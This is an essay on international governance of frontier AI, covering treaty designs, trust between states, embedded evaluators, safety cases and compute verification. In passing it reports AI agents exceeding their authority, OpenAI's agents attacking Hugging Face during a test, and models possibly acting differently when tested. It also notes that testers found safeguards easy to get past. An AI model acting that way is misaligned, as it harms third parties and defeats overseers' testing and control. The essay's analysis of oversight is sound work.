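### Designs for something stronger

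Natorski cites a survey that mapped 47 proposals for new institutions. The proposals differ most in whom they would restrain, and a design that suits one of the three threats may do little about another.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that national rules work reasonably well for products on the market but less well when countries are racing to develop the technology. For powerful military technology, they find a strong precedent for only one kind of multilateral agreement. That precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states keep their weapons and the other members promise not to acquire any. An AI version would keep the most dangerous systems in a few countries and add rules on how those countries may use them.

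Non-proliferation would help most against misuse, because criminals and terrorists would have fewer places to get a dangerous model. To achieve this, it would have to stop companies from publishing the parameters of their best models. It would do little about AI agents that exceed their authority, because the leading laboratories would be allowed to continue their work. Countries without frontier models would have to agree to go without them indefinitely. China's ambassador told the Security Council that he wanted wider access to the technology, so a treaty would have to offer these countries something substantial in exchange.

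A second possibility is to limit what every state may develop or use and check that all comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a technology cap if states enforce it themselves and international verification if an international body does. It addresses the danger from agents best, because it applies to the laboratories where that harm starts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement of this type.

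The strongest states may exclude themselves from this design, even though it formally leaves nobody out. The IAEA's inspections apply largely to regional powers, and the great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Cyber weapons are especially hard to inspect because, unlike explosives, they become less useful once a government reveals them, since its rivals learn which vulnerabilities to fix.

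The third design is an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A monopoly would end the race between laboratories, which gives them one reason to neglect precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to need less invasive monitoring, presumably because inspectors would only have to check whether anyone else was running a frontier project, not whether each project was safe. But private developers would lose their frontier business, and states would lose some sovereignty. The organisation could also have an accident, and its members would have no other frontier laboratory to turn to for help.

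Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which of these regimes is most feasible. Their caution seems justified, because each regime depends on something no one has yet secured: an end to open release, great powers that accept inspectors, or an organisation that rivals would trust with the technology.

Regroup Playbook, an online publication, argues that nuclear weapons are the wrong model for governing AI. Nuclear technology was developed in secret and needs scarce materials, whereas AI is software that people can copy and already use every day. It suggests an organisation like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which grew out of a conference in Chicago in 1944. The United States, which led in aircraft production, wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates never settled that dispute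 and left routes to deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on common rules for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

An international AI body modeled on aviation's would write safety standards, leave national regulators to enforce them, and stay out of disputes over chips and export controls. It could suit countries that compete over AI but want to prevent accidents that could harm each other. It would be most clearly useful against AI agents that exceed their authority, through common rules for containment and shared reports of near misses. It might also help developers protect their models from theft. But standards for civilian companies would not restrain a secret military project or an attacker who already had a suitable model.

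Regroup Playbook also proposes copying aviation's practice of keeping accident investigations separate from legal liability, so that people report honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the reports against them. Australia's plan for penalties and Spielkamp's demand for prison sentences could have the opposite effect, because a developer that expects punishment for every intrusion it finds has less reason to search billions of old runs for more. Aviation regulators still punish gross negligence, and an AI body could do the same, but developers and victims would disagree about which incidents qualified, and OpenAI's failure to act on the signs it saw in May would be hard to classify.

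Zelikow and colleagues propose three circles of international cooperation, built outwards from America's allies. The first is for the core members of a defensive coalition, the second for AI producers, and the third for the wider community worried about the risks. Members of the first circle could share intelligence about cyber and biological threats that they would never give to a UN body, but the circle would leave out China and most small states. If membership of the second circle really depended on who makes frontier AI, it would have to include China, and its members would need rules that did not assume friendship. Separate circles let a government share different things with different partners, which would be difficult in a single universal body.

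### Would a smaller club help?

ICAO also began without a major power, the Soviet Union, which stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined only in 1970. The other countries still benefited from common rules before then. But ICAO is an imperfect precedent for AI, because a country can refuse to let an unsafe foreign airliner land but has no comparable way to keep out an open-weight model or a stray AI agent.

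The network version of the two-state model gives a rough idea of how much a partial club reduces risk. Suppose there are two careless neighbours, each with probability q of causing a loss of 100. If q is 0.5, reforming one of them cuts the imported risk from 75 to 50, a reduction of only a third. If q is 0.1, the risk falls from 19 to 10, a reduction of nearly half. Leaving out a careless neighbour therefore weakens the club most when each neighbour is likely to cause harm, since the one left out may well cause the loss anyway.

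A club without China could share patches and early warnings about cyber threats, but it could not keep dangerous hacking models scarce for long. For biological threats, it could require its members to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. This would influence Chinese exporters but not suppliers that sell only within China.

The United States is the missing member that matters most at present for governing agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had such incidents, and all four are American. An agreement between the United States and its allies could have covered all of those cases without China. The September statement and the Paris Call include neither country, although the Paris Call covers two of the four companies directly. As Chinese laboratories build more capable agents, an agreement without China will cover less of the danger, even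 if its members keep every promise.

A club could also try to make China want to join by refusing to buy from companies that do not meet its standards. This would work better on cloud services and DNA exports than on free models. It would also work better if China faced an assurance problem rather than an enforcement problem, in which it might prefer to stay outside and pick up the customers the club turned away.

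Small states are easier to leave out of an agreement on frontier laboratories, since they have no such laboratories to regulate and would benefit from the agreement without signing it. But they would have no right to a warning if containment failed, and no say in how much risk the producers accepted. The legislators who support Singapore's treaty make this objection, pointing out that countries without major laboratories are still putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure. Producers could partly meet the objection by promising in their agreement to notify any state affected by an incident, including non-members.

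It could not answer the objection for biology, because an attack can begin in a country with no AI industry. The large states therefore need the small ones to take precautions, and many small states will need money and technical help to do so.

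## When can one state trust another's controls?

Even close allies would have to take a lot on trust. If the United States assured Australia that American laboratories were containing their AI agents, Australian officials would have to believe that the US government cared about harm to Australians, knew how to supervise the laboratories, and had accurate information. A friendly state's controls can fail on any of these three points.

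A friendly government may have aims that compete with its allies' security. When the US National Security Agency kept quiet about the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited, it put its own intelligence work ahead of British patients' safety, though it had no wish to harm them.

A government can also mean well but lack the staff to do the job. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, describes this problem in the American government in June 2026, when officials were deciding whether companies could release their best models but could not tell a company what it had to do to get approval. A few months earlier, the government had dismissed the new head of CAISI, its testing centre, within days of hiring him. CAISI's remaining staff were reportedly ordered to stop work for much of the crisis. The essay relies partly on unnamed sources. CAISI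 was testing Chinese models again by July, but any ally that relied on American testing in June may have been depending on an office that was barely working.

Evidence can be hard to trust even when everyone involved is honest and competent. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)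 reports. His reasons are plausible, but if the estimate is too low, an allied government that planned around it may have controls designed for slower progress than it faces.

### What would a foreign government need to know?

| Control | What a foreign government would want to know |
|---|---|
| Model evaluations | What the model can do in biology, hacking and autonomous work, and how hard the testers tried to find out |
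| Safeguards | How often people get past them, and whether they also cover the developer's internal use |
| Protection against theft | Whether criminals or a foreign intelligence service could copy the model's parameters, also called weights |
| Monitoring | Who watches users and agents, and how soon they would notice an incident |
| Home government's power to intervene | Whether officials can order changes or stop a model, on what grounds, and whether they would warn other states |

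A government's power to intervene reassures other states only if they can predict how the government will use it. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the risks of frontier models and relies instead on emergency export controls and private pressure. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave the company no specific details of the security concern. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with proportionate powers, whose findings allies could eventually recognise. An ally may find the stated reasons for a decision as useful as the decision itself, because it can judge whether they also apply at home.

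### Published reports and joint tests

The easiest source of information is a system card, a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI said in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group concerned with AI risk, that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. System cards are also less suited to showing how well a company protects itself against theft, because a full description of its defences would help thieves.

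A reader also needs to know what kind of check the outsiders made. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that review how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. A review may confirm that the developer followed its procedure even if the procedure was poor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and a model that passes such a test may be able to do much more as an agent with tools.

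National AI institutes can check some of this themselves. In 2024 Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the result with its American counterpart, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version before its release, examining its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and trying known ways around its safeguards. Both found that the safeguards they tested were easy to get past, which matters to any government that might have assumed a model's refusals were reliable.

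The institutes got further in 2025, when each tested different controls on OpenAI's systems. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the work:

- CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent before and after its release and found two new flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to bypass protections, impersonate a user or reach system resources. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.
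- AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it versions with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and access to monitoring models' written reasoning. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by retraining models and changing its enforcement.

This account comes from OpenAI, which gains from looking cooperative, but the flaws suggest that a developer's own tests are not enough. Each government also benefited from fixes prompted by the other's testers. Neither institute was checking whether OpenAI could contain its agents during internal tests, where the 2026 intrusions began.

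Testers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission. But their joint test of Kimi K3 gave the British and American governments no information about its developer's security or the model the developer was training next.

Smaller states can take part too. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports that Anthropic has agreed with the Australian government to carry out joint safety evaluations with Australia's institute, alongside those of the United States, Britain and Japan. It argues that a country without frontier laboratories is a more credible inspector because it has no companies to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. The article concedes that Beijing would still be unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral. Australia's institute also has only A$29.9 million over four years, so it may have more difficulty showing that it is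 competent than that it is independent.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can see how it trains, uses and monitors its models. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic says a credible evaluator needs expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It gave METR this kind of access in October. OpenAI did the same on 16 November for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic differ considerably from those of Apollo's work at OpenAI.

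| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers too risky for security, commercially secret or technically infeasible to share |
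| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the withheld categories | Approved staff only, unless the evaluators first involve OpenAI |
| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR can criticise | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio's review is the one most relevant to a foreign government worried about an epidemic.

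OpenAI's other evaluators have narrower tasks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess its alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which may be what another state most wants to know.

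Many safety researchers say these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose much of what the evaluators see and whom they meet. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

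An evaluator may depend on a company even if it takes no fee. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and computing credits that the companies provide, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked METR's findings could choose another evaluator next time. Accenture, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, has a closer tie because the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has called for a rule against such commercial relationships, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

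Employees also need to feel free to talk to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

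Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an authority that can demand documents and order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Signatories of the White House accord have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord gives foreign governments no right to see the auditors' findings.

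### Can a written argument settle it?

A developer can prepare a safety case to help a government judge whether a system is safe enough to use, which test results alone do not establish. A safety case states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

Apollo's work at OpenAI will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that determined testing does not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The claims are not independent. For example, if the reasoning were hard to detect, a record without any attempts would be poor evidence that none had occurred. A foreign government could use the links between the claims to see which missing piece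 of evidence would most weaken the conclusion.

A written safety case can still be poorly argued. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which is similar to a safety case, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the report's argument relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and wording. METR also thought the report had overlooked a way in which AI could substantially speed up AI research. These criticisms do not show that Anthropic's models were dangerous, but they are a reason for a foreign government to want a qualified critic to challenge a safety case before the government relies on it.

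Reviewers can usually test a company's reasoning better than the facts behind it. In an earlier review, all the non-public evidence METR received came from Anthropic or its staff, through internal documents, written answers and interviews. A company determined to mislead reviewers could choose which documents to share and prepare the answers.

### How airlines' governments check one another

When a plane from one country lands in another, the host government does not repeat every safety check. It relies on the foreign regulator, and on a system that checks whether the regulator does its job:

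1. States agree on standards through ICAO, and these now fill 19 technical annexes, according to Regroup Playbook. A state that departs from a standard must tell the others.
2. The country that registers an aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly and licenses its crew. Other members must accept those certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum.
3. ICAO audits the regulator. Its teams, which include experts lent by member states, check the country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors and the records of their work.
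4. The country receives a score and proposes corrections. ICAO shares the results with other members, and publishes a warning if it finds a serious danger that the country does not quickly fix.
5. Other governments decide whether to restrict that country's airlines.

In 2015 ICAO warned that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. After Thailand reorganised its regulator and recertified its international airlines, ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

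Compliance has risen more slowly worldwide. Countries' average audit score rose from about 60% in the early 2010s to just under 70% a decade later. Accident rates have also fallen to historic lows, but better aircraft and training would have caused some of that decline even without the audits.

A state that recognises another's approvals can also repeat its mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and regulators elsewhere relied heavily on its judgement. Boeing employees had misled the agency about a flight control system that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The agency wanted safe aircraft and had long experience of certifying them, but it lacked accurate evidence. European officials did their own review before letting the plane fly again.

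### How finance ministries do it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. More than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its 40 recommendations. It has no power to fine anyone and relies on reviews by other members:

1. A country describes its laws and institutions, and a team of experts from other countries compares them with the recommendations.
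2. The team visits for about two weeks, questions officials and banks, and judges whether the rules work in practice.
3. Members discuss the report, agree on the ratings and publish them.
4. A country with serious failings usually has about a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, it agrees to an action plan and goes on a public "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", and members may have to take measures against them.
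5. Banks and investors elsewhere treat business with the listed country as riskier, which gives its government a financial reason to act.

There is good evidence that this changes laws. The FATF's own review in 2022 found that countries' satisfactory compliance with its recommendations had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing makes countries more likely to adopt the required laws against financing terrorism. The pressure can be severe. An International Monetary Fund working paper in 2021 estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's economic output.

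Changing practice has been much harder. The same FATF review rated 97% of the countries it had assessed as having low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. A government can pass a law to get off an FATF list without having enough people to enforce it. An AI review that covered only whether countries had laws on frontier models would probably have the same weakness.

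Large countries can also ignore criticism more easily. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. The review may have helped bring about the law, but it did not prevent the US Treasury from exempting American companies in 2025.

### What would carry over to AI?

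Neither aviation nor finance offers a complete model. Auditors need a standard, but Regroup Playbook notes that no globally recognised benchmark for AI models exists yet. They also need colleagues who know the subject, but few governments employ people who can judge a frontier laboratory. The FATF's last full round of reviews took about ten years, while a report on an AI developer may be out of date within months.

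The three threats also need different kinds of review. The financial model suits DNA screening quite well, because many countries have suppliers and some governments may lack the means to supervise them. Reviewers could send test orders and publish a list of countries whose suppliers often filled them. Makers of benchtop machines and chemicals could then apply extra checks to buyers in those countries. These checks might influence suppliers that sell only at home and so aren't affected by American purchasing rules, as long as they import some of their equipment.

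A list of countries with weak controls would be less effective against hacking with open-weight models, because people can download a country's models without doing business there. Only a few governments supervise the leading laboratories, so continuous access would be more useful against agents that exceed their authority than visits to nearly two hundred countries. Auditors could check whether officials in those few governments have seen a laboratory's monitoring records, understand them, and can stop a test. But the main countries under review would be the United States and China, and both are harder to pressure financially than Thailand.

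### Proof over promises

All these arrangements rely partly on goodwill. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that rivals should rely on it as little as possible. Dong argues that China cannot separate an American evaluation system from the interests of the companies whose models it uses, while an open Chinese safety pledge without outside checks gives Washington little reassurance. Dong also thinks terms such as "safety case" have become tools of industrial policy, because they can justify keeping competitors out.

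Dong argues that states can cooperate before they trust each other, contrary to the usual advice. Cold War governments limited their weapons while expecting each other to cheat, because they had ways of checking. For AI, he proposes repeatable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records of what models did. Such records would reduce the need to take evidence on trust, but governments would still have to agree on what to record and how much risk to accept, and be competent enough to understand the records.

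Tests have limits that no agreement can remove. If testers get a model to do something, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they may only have missed the right method. Dong adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Aviation inspectors do not have this problem, because an aircraft part performs the same whether or not it is being inspected. He concludes that checks must be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and that a one-off certificate is not enough.

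That is a good reason to audit the people and procedures around a model as well as the model itself. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Auditing the process can reveal some dangerous failures before a model does anything wrong. An auditor at OpenAI in July could have discovered that a monitoring system was not running, even without predicting what the agents would do.

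## Which commitments can be verified, and how?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the American government. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, they asked the government to help countries work together on technical tools and governance that could control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. IFP complains that "pacing" is vague. But if two rivals agreed to slow down, each would want evidence that the other had done so, and some of the tools would have to provide it.

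Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, as saying of China, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." His claim covers every commitment, but some leave much more evidence than others. A country that promised not to run a very large data centre would struggle to hide one, while a promise not to work on better algorithms would be harder to verify because a few people can do that work at their desks.

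### From a goal to a checkable claim

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum, examine how the goals of AI governance can become concrete claims that someone can check. Take the commitment "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without prior testing". Before anyone could verify it, the negotiators would have to settle at least five points:

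1. **The quantity.** *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a threshold can limit either the total amount of computing or its speed, and that the agreement must say which types of chip the parties have to track.
2. **The run.** Developers train a model in several stages, so the agreement has to say whether to add them together.
3. **The timing of the test.** Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer might instead have to pause when the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP and test the unfinished model before continuing.
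4. **The test.** Someone has to choose the tests, carry them out and decide which results allow the run to continue.
5. **The proof required.** The parties have to agree how sure they need to be, and how quickly they need to know.

IAEA inspectors aim to detect within about a month if a country diverts 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. AI has no equivalent threshold because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous model.

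The promise then becomes four claims: the country has declared every data centre large enough to matter, no undeclared run at those sites has passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the model that the testers examined came from the declared run, and the testers reported the result honestly. Each claim needs different evidence, and a country could prove the last two and still break its promise at an undeclared site.

The claims being verified also have to cover the activities that create the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that requires testing should also specify how developers must contain the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests a broader rule requiring approval before any deployment, including use only inside the company. That would cover more of what went wrong in 2026 than a limit on training, but inspectors would have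 far more activity to check.

### What chips and electricity can tell an inspector

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

about three times the threshold. The run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP on its 29th day, so an inspector who came every three months might arrive two months too late.

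Counting the chips gives the inspector an upper limit on how much computation a site can do. At full capacity, this site could do at most about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A site with 1,000 of the same chips, at 40% use, would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the inspector could clear it without knowing anything about its work.

Electricity use provides a second check. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts (an assumed figure), the large site draws 140 megawatts. If the meter had shown only 14 megawatts throughout, no more than about 10,000 chips could have been working at that rate, and they would have done about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A reading of 140 megawatts would be harder to interpret, because the chips might have been training a model or answering customers' questions. Chip counts and total power are therefore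 better for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. The inspector also has to know the type of chip, since newer ones do more computing with the same electricity.

A fixed threshold covers less each year because developers find more efficient methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the example would change as follows:

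| Years from now | FLOP needed for an equally capable model | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 410 |

By the second year, a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. The parties could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones. They also could not safely fix the schedule in advance, because a single invention can sharply reduce the computing needed. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years' normal progress.

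The threshold would remain useful. The leading developers keep increasing the size of their training runs, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would still apply to the newest and most capable models. It would give the world some warning before smaller developers could reproduce each ability, much as limits on American models now delay attackers who wait for open-weight ones.

### Checks by people

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the oversight approach, people examine a developer's records, interview its staff and watch its tests. This approach includes embedding evaluators in laboratories and giving whistle-blowers legal protection.

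The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. China's latest safety framework also recommends, but does not require, that developers check safety during training, and no independent evaluator has a right to stay in the laboratory. China's government may therefore be able to learn much of what a foreign government would want to know, but its rules do not require it to tell anyone abroad.

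Oversight is the most mature approach and the quickest to set up, but auditors may learn more than the host would like, or too little to verify the commitment. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. For the example commitment, an auditor could read a log showing that the developer paused at 10²⁶ FLOP and tested the model, but could not tell by looking at the chips whether the log was true.

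### Checks by proof

Proof-based methods try to establish whether a log is true without showing the verifier everything. They rely on a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically work out the data from the hash. A developer can therefore hand over hashes of its model and training data, then reveal the originals later in a secure place to show that it has not altered them since.

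*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to companies that hire a provider to adapt or run an AI model. The process has four steps:

1. The provider divides the computation into blocks and records a hash of the state at the boundaries of each block.
2. The verifier picks some blocks and obtains the data needed to run them.
3. A protected part of a processor, which the provider cannot look into or alter, repeats those blocks.
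4. The verifier compares the results with the records, allowing for small differences because computers do not all round numbers identically.

Checking a sample can be effective because the provider does not know which blocks the verifier will choose. If 1% of the blocks were false and the verifier checked 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Such a check shows that the declared work is genuine, but not that it was the only work done. To rule out other work, the verifier has to account for the data centre's capacity. In the example, the chips could do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40% use. The developer would have to prove how it used just over two-thirds of that capacity to exclude an extra run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 99.7% to exclude one of 10²⁴ FLOP. Verification therefore has to be much more intrusive and exact for a low threshold than for a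 high one.

These methods keep model parameters and training data secret in principle, but they are less mature than audits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that proofs of how a developer trained a model need more research and development. It also discusses schemes that would require several parties to approve a large training run cryptographically before it could start, but reports that nobody has built a prototype.

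Small trials of proof by repetition have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, says the firm is building a pilot that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification devices on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the devices, controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting the field, so the results of Lucid's tests will be more convincing.

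### Checks built into the infrastructure

Infrastructure-based verification gathers evidence from chips, cables and power supplies. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board favours verifying computing power because frontier AI needs a great deal of it, the hardware is physical and countable, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

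Several tests in 2026 suggest that measurements of power use can reveal more than the total amount used. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of one H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip worked with 17 open-weight language models or did 25 other kinds of computing. Their method was 97% accurate at distinguishing training, inference (the use of a finished model) and other work, even for models that had not been used to develop it.

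A government would find it easier to monitor one power supply than 100,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the repeating rhythm training produces in a site's total electricity use. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, and it needed only two meter readings a second. When the operator tried to hide the training, the method still caught at least 87% of runs over a day in the worst case. In small experiments, the most effective way of hiding training also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

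These results contradict the claim that verification is impossible, but they come from a single chip and from simulations. If one workload in 1,000 were a forbidden training run, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give inspectors about ten false alarms for every real one. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer check before anyone accuses a rival of cheating.

Other designs measure different things:

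- *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses sensors that chips already contain, so the check does not slow the work down. The other side has to trust the readings.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, for later comparison with what the operator declared. It is still a schematic design, and it does nothing about chips the operator has not declared.
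- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes up a narrower question than Gargiulo and Kulp: whether a chip is doing the particular work its operator has declared.

A power meter reveals little about a model, which makes it easier to accept than an inspector who reads code. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the developer tested the model. To verify the example commitment, states would probably have to combine all three approaches, using meters to detect a large training run, proofs to identify the resulting model, and people to judge the tests.

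### What could be ready in five years?

The most thorough study of the subject is cautiously optimistic. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that:

- developers can spread the training of a large model over several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so that small sites matter as well as large ones;
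- algorithms may improve quickly;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- future treaties may have to cover even this secret work.

If a scheme would work under these conditions, it should also work under easier ones. Harack and colleagues judge several kinds of agreement:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
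| Share knowledge of AI risks, or AI chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Many agreements could be verified without speculative new technology, though some need major investment. Rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields, particularly weapons, face severe technical and political barriers. States' current research and policy choices can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to their security.

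The five-year "yes" for data centres depends heavily on whether the new equipment is built into AI chips or attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think it would take years to design verification into the chips and replace enough of the old ones, and there is no obvious way to prove that such a complex chip contains no hidden functions. Simpler devices attached to the network could take as little as several months to design, build and install. Both sides could make these devices together in an older kind of chip factory, so neither would have to trust the other's product.

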